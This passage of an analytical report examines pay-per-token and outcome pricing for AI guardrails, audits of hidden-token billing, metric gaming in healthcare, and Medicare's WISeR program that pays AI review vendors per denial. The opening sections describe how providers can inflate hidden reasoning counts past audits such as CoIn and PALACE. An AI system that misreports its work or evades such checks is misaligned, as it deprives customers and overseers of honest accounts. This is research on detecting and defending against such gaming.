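Researchers have proposed several audits. In Sun and colleagues' method, the provider commits to a digital fingerprint of each hidden token, and an outside auditor spot-checks how many tokens there are and whether they relate to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* presents PALACE, which estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer.

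*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for misreported token counts in text that the customer can see. An auditor who knows the model's probabilities compares each reported count with the average for the same text. The test accumulates evidence as it goes and flags a dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

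All three audits can fail against a provider that prepares for them. In experiments on public datasets, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (*Token Inflation*, 2026) inflated hidden token counts by an average of 1,469% without detection by CoIn, which would turn a $100 bill into one of about $1,569. They reached 247% against PALACE when the provider supplied the auditor's training data, and 51% against the statistical test even though the customer could read all the reasoning. These experiments are not evidence that any provider actually does this.

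Hoque and colleagues trace the failures to a common cause, the auditor's reliance on evidence the provider controls. They recommend secure hardware that certifies the computation, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that reruns the request.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes cryptographic proof practical by requiring it for only a small random share of requests. A provider gains little unless it cheats often, and a random sample easily catches frequent cheating. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects only 1% of the bad answers but never flags an honest provider. Auditing about 3,000 requests then gives a 95% chance of catching the cheating, however many requests the service handles. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. The method assumes that the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

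Bills that pass through a broker need a further check, because the broker could charge for one genuine call twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the parties sign a record of each call and an auditor matches these records one to one with the receipts behind the bill. The prototype ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed across five models.

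Most guardrail buyers would spend more on these measures than they would save by preventing padding. The measures make more sense for a large buyer whose monitoring runs on expensive reasoning models.

### Computer-aided mammography

The closest precedent for paying extra each time someone uses a detection tool is in medicine. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to investigate them further. US regulators approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

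Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined whether the software being paid for made screening more accurate. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The sample covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

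| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. The study adjusted for patients' age and several other factors, but it was not a randomized trial, so radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult cases.

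Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for the software, and many private insurers more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year and questioned whether the payments should continue. In an accompanying commentary, summarized in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, the physician Joshua Fenton called on Medicare to stop covering the software. Medicare stopped paying separately for it in 2017, when new billing codes included it in the price of the mammogram.

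The timing suggests that the higher payment helped the software spread but does not prove it, because digital mammography was spreading in the same years. Medicare paid the clinics that chose to use the software, which gave them a reason to use more of it, whereas a guardrail buyer pays the fee itself and has a reason to use less. The precedent therefore applies best where someone other than the buyer covers the cost, such as a client who reimburses a contractor for each check. It also shows that a detection tool can stay in wide use for over a decade with little evidence of benefit when nobody's payment depends on its accuracy.

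The same dispute has continued over newer medical AI. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per use for Viz LVO, which checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Ravi Parikh and Lorens Helmchen argued in 2022 that paying per use could encourage overuse, and suggested alternatives such as paying for outcomes and time-limited reimbursement. Supporters of separate payment usually argue that hospitals would otherwise be slow to adopt useful tools.

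### The case for usage pricing

Usage pricing has two advantages for guardrails. The vendor gains nothing from biased verdicts, apart from the small effect of blocked questions, and when the price depends on characters, the buyer can check the bill against its own logs. Microsoft, for example, counts a 7,500-character text as eight records and a 500-character text as one. Under an outcome contract, the two sides would have to agree on which blocks were correct before they could settle the bill.

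Usage pricing also makes it easy for the buyer to keep control of the threshold. If attacks increase, the shop can move from the middle setting to the strict one and pay almost the same fee. Under the block fee, the same change would triple the shop's bill. Under the approval fee, the vendor would lose income and might resist the change.

Since the fee does not reward a better detector, the buyer has to create that incentive by testing the control and being willing to switch. Low prices make this easier. Running a second guardrail on the same million requests would cost the shop roughly another $900, and the cases where the two disagree would be a good place to look for errors.

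## Defining the outcome, and how definitions are gamed

An outcome contract needs a rule for deciding when a payable result has occurred. Several companies that sell AI customer service agents publish their rules. These differ considerably, even though they are all meant to measure something as simple as whether the agent answered the customer's question.

### What counts as a resolution

Intercom bills for a resolution when its agent, Fin, gives an answer and the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". An earlier version of Intercom's rules, *Fin resolutions*, gave the customer 24 hours to come back, but the current version doesn't state a period.

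After 72 hours without a follow-up, Zendesk has a language model evaluate the conversation. If the model judges that the agent resolved the request satisfactorily, Zendesk bills for a "verified resolution". Otherwise it records a "contained resolution", which is free.

In July 2026 Salesforce added a ready-made Help Agent to Agentforce, priced at $2 per resolution rather than per conversation. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, defined a resolution for Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The session must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without the customer going to a human, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive.

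| | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce's Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Intercom, by fixed rules | A language model run by Zendesk | Salesforce, by fixed rules |
| Waiting period | None stated (formerly 24 hours) | 72 hours | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for voice |
| Does silence count? | Yes, after an answer | Only if the model is satisfied | Yes, after two turns |
| What prevents the charge | A request for more help, even in a later billing period if it comes in the same conversation | A follow-up within 72 hours, or a "no" from the model | Negative feedback, or a move to a human without positive feedback |

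Salesforce now owns two of these definitions. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Intercom, which had renamed itself Fin, on 10 September 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

Sessions in which the customer says nothing are hard to classify, because the customer may be satisfied, busy or fed up. At the launch of the Help Agent, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But Raje told Martin that the company cannot see why someone closes a tab, and that it bills for a silent session once the time runs out. Salesforce therefore waives the charge for an unhappy customer only if they say they are unhappy or ask for a human. Intercom is more open about this, stating in its documentation that it charges when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.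 It also counts a voice call, which costs $1.99, as a resolution if the call drops for any reason after one answer.

Zendesk's rule is stricter, and in its marketing Zendesk criticizes rivals for counting conversations that end without solving anything, such as when a customer asks about a refund and hears only that refunds take five to seven business days. However, the independent verification Zendesk promised is done by its own evaluation model, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*. The seller therefore still controls the model that decides what counts as resolved, even if that model is independent of the agent. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, calls a vendor in this position "el árbitro en nómina" (the referee on the payroll).

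One Intercom customer checked Fin's results by hand and posted them on the company's forum (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*). Fin had marked 16 of its 40 conversations as resolved, but the customer judged that 9 of the 16 were not. That cuts the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, apparently a slip). If Intercom billed all 16, each real resolution cost $2.26 rather than the list price of $0.99. The sample is tiny and was graded by an annoyed customer, but any buyer can do the same sort of check. Intercom had announced that a reply from the buyer's own staff would cancel the charge, then said the announcement was a mistake. Only the end customer's request for help cancels it. Another thread on the forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, therefore suggests exporting a month of conversations and checking which ones the end customer reopened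 and which ones a staff member answered.

Unusual cases can also matter. Intercom states that it never charges when a customer asks for a human, but according to the same document, it does charge if the buyer has told Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without providing it.

Vendors can also change the definition during the contract. Intercom has widened its billable unit to include some conversations that Fin hands to a human, if the buyer set up the procedure to end in a handoff. It argues that Fin does valuable work before then. Zendesk has narrowed its unit. Under the rules it introduced in 2024, an automatic reply to certain sorted tickets counted as a resolution if neither the customer nor the buyer's staff replied within 72 hours, so a buyer could be charged for a ticket its staff had been slow to answer. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*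 (2026) ended that charge.

In the same announcement, Zendesk changed the formula for the "automated resolution rate" on buyers' dashboards to include contained resolutions. If 450 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and another 150 are contained, the rate rises overnight from 45% to 60%, although the agent is no better. The change does not affect Zendesk's bill, but a bonus tied to that rate would have paid out only because the formula changed.

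Intercom's price list also includes a fee similar to the approval fee discussed earlier. When Fin screens sales prospects, Intercom earns $9.99 for each one that Fin qualifies for a sales call or trial and $0.99 for each one it disqualifies. The buyer writes the criteria, which limits the room for bias, but Intercom still earns about ten times as much when Fin qualifies a doubtful prospect as when it disqualifies one. There appears to be no public evidence on whether this has affected Fin's decisions.

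### Family doctors and the patients they leave out

The evidence on how people respond to such definitions is much better in healthcare. In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays general practices (family doctors' offices) for meeting quality targets. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reports that the early version had 146 indicators worth 1,050 points, and that an average practice could earn about £130,000 a year from it. The scheme has provided between 8% and 25% of practices' income over the years, according to *General practice characteristics associated with pay-for-performance in the UK* (Srai, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025).

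Many of the clinical indicators are ratios:

score = N / (P − E)

N is the number of patients who meet the target, P is the number the practice reports as having the disease, and E is the number it excludes as unsuitable. Doctors may exclude patients who, for example, are terminally ill or have ignored three invitations to attend. Without exclusions, the scheme would pay doctors to give patients treatment that might harm them.

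One indicator gives up to 19 points for controlling the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. Points rise linearly as the share of patients with controlled blood pressure goes from 25% to 70%, and then stop rising. If a practice has 100 such patients and controls the blood pressure of 63, it earns about 16 points. It can earn all 19 by getting seven more patients' blood pressure under control. It can also exclude ten of the patients who missed the target, which is probably much less work and also brings the share to 70% (63 of 90).

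Gravelle and colleagues used the upper limit to test for gaming at 916 Scottish practices. Excluding more patients could raise a practice's pay only if it was below the limit, and the payment per point rose by 75% in the second year. In that year, the practices that had been below the limit excluded more patients than the others. The researchers estimate that these practices may have wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients, or 10.9% of all exclusions, though other figures in the paper imply about 1.3% of patients. Practices above the limit reported 3.5% more disease than they would have below it. That also fits the incentives, since a practice with a full score earns more when it reports more patients with the disease.

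How much gaming this amounts to is disputed. In English data from the first year, Tim Doran and colleagues found that excluding patients was the strongest predictor of a practice's score, according to Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009). But the median practice excluded only 6% of patients, and only a small number appeared to have scored well by excluding many. Doran's team later studied 8,105 practices and concluded that gaming was rare, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*.

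*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that excluded patients are slightly more likely to be old, poor and ill with several diseases, and are more likely to die in the following year. Doctors may be neglecting these patients, or they may be properly excluding people who are dying. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* reports that practices that left the scheme tended to exclude fewer patients. Neither paper could establish whether the exclusions were justified.

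Gravelle and colleagues also found that practices did a good deal of work they weren't paid for. About 91% of practices scored above the upper limits, and they could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. A guardrail vendor may not feel the same duty toward an online shop's customers that doctors feel toward their patients.

### Hospital readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to American hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions. The maximum cut started at 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatients and rose to 3%. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients as ill as its own, so the result depends on what counts as a readmission and on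 how ill the patients appear in their records.

In a 2016 study, Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues found that the readmission rate for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while the share of patients who came back for an "observation stay" rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. A patient under observation may spend the night in a hospital bed but is officially an outpatient, so the stay doesn't count as a readmission. Although the rise in observation stays was more than half as large as the fall in readmissions, Zuckerman and colleagues did not think relabelling explained the fall, because hospitals where observation stays grew more did not tend to have larger falls in readmissions. However, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2019) counted every return to hospital, including emergency visits, and found that total returns had gone up.

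Researchers also disagree about how ill the patients were. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63% of the apparent fall in readmissions to hospitals recording more severe illness, which raises the expected number of readmissions. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, at about the time the program was announced, a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list many more diagnoses per patient. Patients could therefore look sicker on paper even if no hospital was trying to game the formula. Allowing for the new standard cut the estimated improvement by 48%.

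The most serious question is whether some patients died because hospitals were reluctant to readmit them. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia after the program began, though not for heart attacks. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018), using similar data, found no increase that they could attribute to the program, partly because deaths after heart failure had already been rising. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the program, and more data of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. A guardrail buyer who introduced outcome pay for all its traffic on the same day would also struggle to tell what would have happened without the change.

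### Four hours in the emergency department

In the early 2000s the English government told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Most of the pressure came from published ratings and the risk that managers of failing hospitals would lose their jobs, rather than from payments.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) documented how hospitals gamed the waiting-time target. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they entered the department. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Hospitals also reported markedly better figures than an independent survey of patients found. Ambulance services had a separate target of eight minutes for life-threatening calls, and their recorded response times had a suspicious spike just below eight minutes. Inspectors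 found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of the times.

Yet the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found the same kind of spike just before four hours, and used its size to estimate how long the patients would otherwise have waited. By their estimate, the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, which cost money, but the researchers think the shorter waits saved the lives.

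Bevan and Hood's evidence is compatible with this result, since hospitals can game the target for some patients and still treat most patients sooner. So gaming alone is not enough reason to reject an outcome contract. The buyer also has to ask what the vendor would have done without the contract.

*From Volume to Value*, a 2026 systematic review, concludes that financial incentives in primary care may improve some processes, such as preventive services and chronic disease management. The evidence of better results for patients was less consistent, and the certainty of the evidence overall ranged from very low to moderate. Some of the measured gains may also reflect better record-keeping. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* cites a finding that annual recording of five health indicators rose by 19.9% when the scheme began. A guardrail buyer should likewise expect outcome pay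 to improve the vendor's reports more reliably than it reduces harm.

### Gaming a guardrail contract

Every method in the table except case splitting has a precedent in the examples above. Intercom guards against case splitting by charging at most once per conversation, but its refund rule covers only customers who return to the same conversation, so a customer who starts a new one could generate a second charge.

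| Method | How a guardrail vendor could use it | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Changing who counts | It marks missed attacks as out of scope, for example because they are in an unsupported language | Exclusions are far more common among misses than among catches, and rise when the score is just below a target |
| Relabelling severity | It logs ordinary abuse as "critical" because critical blocks pay more | The share of critical cases jumps, but reviewers who cannot see the labels or dates find old and new cases equally serious |
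| Shifting timing | It runs a different setting in test weeks, or closes alerts just before a deadline | Times bunch just inside the limit, or results change when the test ends |
| Splitting cases | It bills every retry by one attacker as a new attack | Paid blocks grow faster than the number of accounts behind them |
| Neglecting what is unmeasured | It lowers the threshold because the contract counts only catches | Appeals, complaints and abandoned sessions rise along with blocks |

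Exclusions can change a score a lot. Suppose a contract pays a bonus if the guardrail stops 95% of attacks, and it stops 900 out of 1,000. The vendor can reach the target by declaring 53 of the 100 misses out of scope, since 900/947 is just over 95%. The buyer can detect this by recalculating the score with the excluded attacks included.

The vendor could also influence how many attacks are counted, as doctors could influence how many patients are counted as having a disease. If the contract rewards the share of *detected* attacks that the guardrail blocks, a guardrail that detects half of all attacks and blocks all of those scores 100%, because the undetected attacks aren't counted. To avoid this, the buyer needs its own count of attacks, or at least an estimate that doesn't come from the vendor's detector.

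A vendor paid per "attack blocked" can earn money without preventing any harm, because many messages that look like attacks are harmless. A bored customer might tell the shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions when the chatbot has no secrets to reveal and no refunds to issue. The shop's own security scanner might send thousands of test prompts. At the middle setting in the earlier example, the guardrail stops 9,000 harmful requests per million, which would cost $900 at $0.10 each. If a scanner adds 50,000 harmless probes and the guardrail blocks them all, the bill rises to $5,900 without making the shop any safer.

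To find out how much of the bill is for probes, the shop can replay a random sample of the blocked messages against a test copy of the chatbot with the guardrail switched off. If very few of them lead to a leak or an improper refund, the shop is mostly paying to block messages that would have done no harm. It may still want them blocked, since attackers often try harmless messages before harmful ones, but it should pay less for those blocks than for ones that prevent a leak or an improper refund.

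Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that vendors will neglect unmeasured tasks, and this may be the hardest of the five problems to see in the vendor's own logs. A blocked customer who gives up leaves the same record as a blocked attacker who gives up. If a block counts as correct under the contract whenever nobody contests it, the vendor is paid on the same assumption as Intercom is for its assumed resolutions. There is a similar concern about the companies that use AI to review Medicare treatment requests and earn a share of the savings from denials.

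All of these signs can have innocent causes. A new wave of attacks can raise the share of critical cases, much as the new claim forms made hospital patients look sicker. A vendor that works hard to meet a deadline will finish many cases just before it, as English hospitals did. A suspicious pattern therefore justifies examining a sample of cases by hand, but it does not prove a breach of contract.

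There is no public record of a guardrail vendor gaming its contract in any of these ways, which isn't surprising because no guardrail appears to be publicly sold at an outcome price. The healthcare evidence is probably a better guide to how vendors could game a contract than to how often they would. A doctor has to game an exclusion rule one patient at a time and face each patient afterwards, while a software vendor can change a setting or a label for every customer at once.

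## Paying for each denial: Medicare's AI reviewers

The closest current example of an AI gatekeeper paid by outcome is a US government program, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Since January 2026, six technology companies have reviewed treatment requests for Medicare patients in six states, and Medicare pays them for the requests they turn down. This payment resembles the fee per block in the shop example, which produced rejection bias.

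### How the reviews work

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or risk not being paid. Private insurers use it routinely, including in Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), traditional Medicare rarely used it.

For WISeR, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose 13 services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) cites a government inspector's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years.

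Each state has one vendor. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. A doctor sends in the patient's records, and the vendor should decide within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. Software can approve a request quickly, but a clinician must review it before the vendor denies it (CMS calls a denial a "non-affirmation"). After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request without limit and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, wait for Medicare to deny the claim, and appeal. If the doctor never asks for approval, the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays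 it, and earns a share of the savings if it denies the claim.

Medicare's regular contractors still process the claims, but they have to follow the vendor's decision. CMS pays those contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more from denying a claim than from approving it. The contrast is drawn in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. (Medicare's recovery auditors do work for a share of what they find, but only after Medicare has paid.)

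### The payment formula

For each denial that stands, the vendor receives

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently spent when a patient in the area received the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because the older reviews would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% for vendors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for those that earn less.

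Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%. A vendor with the best quality score earns $900 for a denial and nothing for an approval. With the worst score, it still earns $810 for a denial.

The quality multiplier therefore does little to curb rejection bias. A vendor with a top score and 100 denials earns $90,000. If it added 12 wrongful denials that nobody contested, it would earn $90,720, even if its score fell to the bottom band as a result.

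Medicare also has little financial reason to prevent wrongful denials. In the shop example, a wrongful block costs the buyer $1, but a wrongful denial of the $4,000 service saves Medicare about $3,100 after it pays the vendor, while the patient and the doctor bear the harm. CMS has legal duties to patients and answers to Congress, but a bias toward denial benefits its budget as well as the vendor's.

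The definition of the outcome is also broader than preventing unnecessary treatment. A vendor may deny a request because of technical errors or missing documents, and CMS can pay for that denial if the request contained the basic data it needs for its calculation. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of whatever care the patient receives instead. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that by the time approval came for one patient's back procedure, the patient had gone to the hospital for more expensive care. If the vendor had denied that request and the denial had stood, CMS would have paid the vendor even though Medicare saved nothing.

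### What a wrongful denial earns

The vendor loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. If CMS has already paid the vendor, it takes the money back. The expected payment for a wrongful denial is therefore

expected payment = payment × (1 − a × b)

where a is the chance that the doctor persists and b is the chance that persistence succeeds. Persistence also costs the vendor money, because it has to review the request again.

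In the table, doctors who persist succeed 80% of the time, and each of them causes one extra review that costs the vendor $100. The table compares the $4,000 service with a $400 service, for which the vendor is paid $90 per denial. All these figures are hypothetical.

| Doctors who persist | Vendor's expected gain, $4,000 service | Vendor's expected gain, $400 service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $818 | $73 |
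| 50% | $490 | $4 |
| 90% | $162 | −$65 |

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, vendors have a reason to decide accurately the first time because they pay for all later reviews themselves. In the table, this holds for the cheap service if most doctors persist. For the expensive one, the vendor would expect to gain $80 from a wrongful denial even if every doctor persisted. Taking back the payment without adding a penalty is a limited deterrent because it only returns the vendor to where it would have been if it had approved the request.

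The table leaves out the cost of the clinician's first review, which the vendor avoids when its software approves a request. Including it would make denials look somewhat less attractive, especially for cheap services. If money influences the vendors, wrongful denials should be most common among expensive treatments such as implanted stimulators. There appears to be no published breakdown that would test this.

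It is also unclear how many doctors persist after a refusal. The best clue is a Washington Post analysis of Texas, summarized by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). The vendor there initially approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after human review. If the later approvals came from resubmissions, doctors reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals (58%), and the vendor earned nothing from those.

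Experience in Medicare Advantage is less encouraging. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats cited a 2018 inspector general's report that found insurers reversed 75% of appealed denials (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). But patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of denials. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than filing an appeal, so probably more than 1% of denied requests are resubmitted.

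Customers would probably challenge a guardrail's blocks much less often than doctors appeal Medicare denials. A doctor has a patient in pain, a billing office and a letter explaining the denial, while a blocked customer rarely reports the problem. If a guardrail contract refunded the fee for each overturned block, the buyer would therefore recover little unless it looked for wrongful blocks itself.

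If a doctor waits past the 120-day limit to request the service again and then wins approval, the vendor keeps its payment for the original denial. If the vendor denies the later request too, the guide's definitions seem to allow a second payment, because CMS treats the request as new. But CMS's summary of the payment rules provides for only one payment per patient for a given service.

### Safeguards

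Besides relying on refunds, CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm that a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria before the vendor denies it. Virtix Health promises on its *WISeR Model* page that a board-certified physician reviews every denial. But the clinicians work for the vendor and may defer to its software. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that the vendor denied a request on the ground that the patient had numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. Doctors suspect that AI errors cause some of these denials. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any such errors.

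CMS also audits the vendors' decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria. Audits are probably the most important safeguard, because they can find a wrongful denial that nobody contests. Through the quality score, they can affect at most a tenth of a vendor's pay, but CMS can also demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the vendor from the program. Removal would cost a vendor far more than a poor score, but the threat may be less credible because it would leave CMS without a reviewer in the state the vendor covers.

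Finally, CMS is exempting doctors with good records from review. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. Vendors may lower the 90% bar but not raise it. The first exemptions were due in July 2026 and last at least a year. The exemptions should spare many careful doctors, but the vendor's own decisions determine who qualifies. At the 90% bar, a doctor with ten requests doesn't qualify if two are denied and the denials aren't overturned.

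### The first months

Much of what is known about the vendors' conduct comes from about 1,000 pages of CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents these records. EFF reports that two vendors alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved.

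These numbers are consistent with rejection bias, but they don't establish it. CMS chose the services because it suspected misuse, and doctors were new to the paperwork, so even an unbiased reviewer might have denied many requests. For the same reasons, it is hard to conclude much by comparing the Texas approval rates with the 92% national rate in Medicare Advantage, which the Washington Post analysis also reported. Friese's claim that Humata gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases is no more informative, because it covers only cases where the clinical data support approval.

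About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Vendors earn nothing for approvals, so this plan would have left Innovaccer with no income from prior authorization in the meantime. The same payment formula applies to all six vendors, so the difference between Innovaccer's plan and Virtix's denials must have other causes, such as how ready each company was.

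Delays were common. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the program, reports in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* that responses to the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approvals that used to come within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. CMS's own records also show widespread delays.

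Cantwell's report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose doctor recommended a steroid injection for severe back pain. Virtix, the state's reviewer, denied the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application. While he waited, Edgerly could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. Under the payment rules, Virtix would have lost its fee for the denial when it reversed the decision, but would not have owed Edgerly anything for the wait.

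The delays are weak evidence of rejection bias because a vendor earns nothing from a request until it makes a decision. They may be better evidence of cost-cutting or poor preparation. Hiring too few reviewers saves the vendor money, and late decisions affect its pay mainly through the quality score.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces more than 800 further pages that EFF published in October 2026. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters and the replies.

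| Vendor | Date of letter | CMS's concern | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | 6 February | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer | 20 February | Its portal missed an extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payments | None released |
| Zyter | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Cited a "compressed onboarding timeline" and technical problems that did not affect clinical reviews |
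| Virtix | 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

CMS questions the denials only in its letter to Virtix. The other three letters are about late or missing work. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. They show that CMS was watching the vendors and was prepared to threaten their pay within weeks of the launch. A company buying a guardrail would need staff to watch the vendor and be prepared to threaten its pay.

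### Did patients receive less care?

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota led it, and Michael Barnett of Brown University was a co-author. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patients' electronic health records, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services each month. They compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

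*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, from the University of Minnesota, reports how much use fell in the WISeR states relative to the trend elsewhere.

| Service | First six months | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | 15% | About 21% | About 9% |
| Other targeted services | About 20% | 21% | 18% |

The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. Use of those services did not fall significantly, so a general trend in the six states is unlikely to explain the results. Prior authorization almost certainly reduced the use of the targeted services.

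The study cannot show whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary, which Neprash calls "the key question we can't yet answer" (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Similarly, a shop whose refunds fell after it installed a guardrail would not know whether it had stopped thieves or honest customers.

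The study also can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of review itself, because prior authorization and per-denial payment began at the same time in all six states. Use could have fallen because vendors denied requests, because decisions came late, or because doctors decided that requesting approval wasn't worth the trouble. Vendors earn money only from denials, and any reviewer, however paid, could have caused the delays or discouraged doctors from asking.

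Results for individual states might help. If Innovaccer approved everything at first, as it planned, denials cannot explain an early fall in Ohio. Comparing WISeR with the regular contractors would also be useful. They already handle prior authorization for some hospital outpatient procedures, and CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. If WISeR vendors denied more requests of similar merit than these contractors did, the payment rule would be a likely cause. No such comparison appears to have been published.

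The drop in back injections shrank by more than half between the first quarter and the second. The researchers suggest that doctors may have learned to meet the requirements, or that the new process may have begun to work better. In either case, part of the early drop had little to do with the merits of the treatment. The drop in the other services shrank much less. Some of those services, such as implanted stimulators and neck surgery, cost far more than an injection, so the difference is consistent with vendors resisting expensive treatments. But it could also arise because doctors who order injections every week learn the new rules faster than those who rarely order a stimulator.

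### The program in Congress

GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO replied that the notice transferred decisions to companies that used a new review method and were paid in a new way, both of which could affect whether Medicare approves a claim. GAO was assessing potential effects and did not find that the vendors had denied claims improperly.

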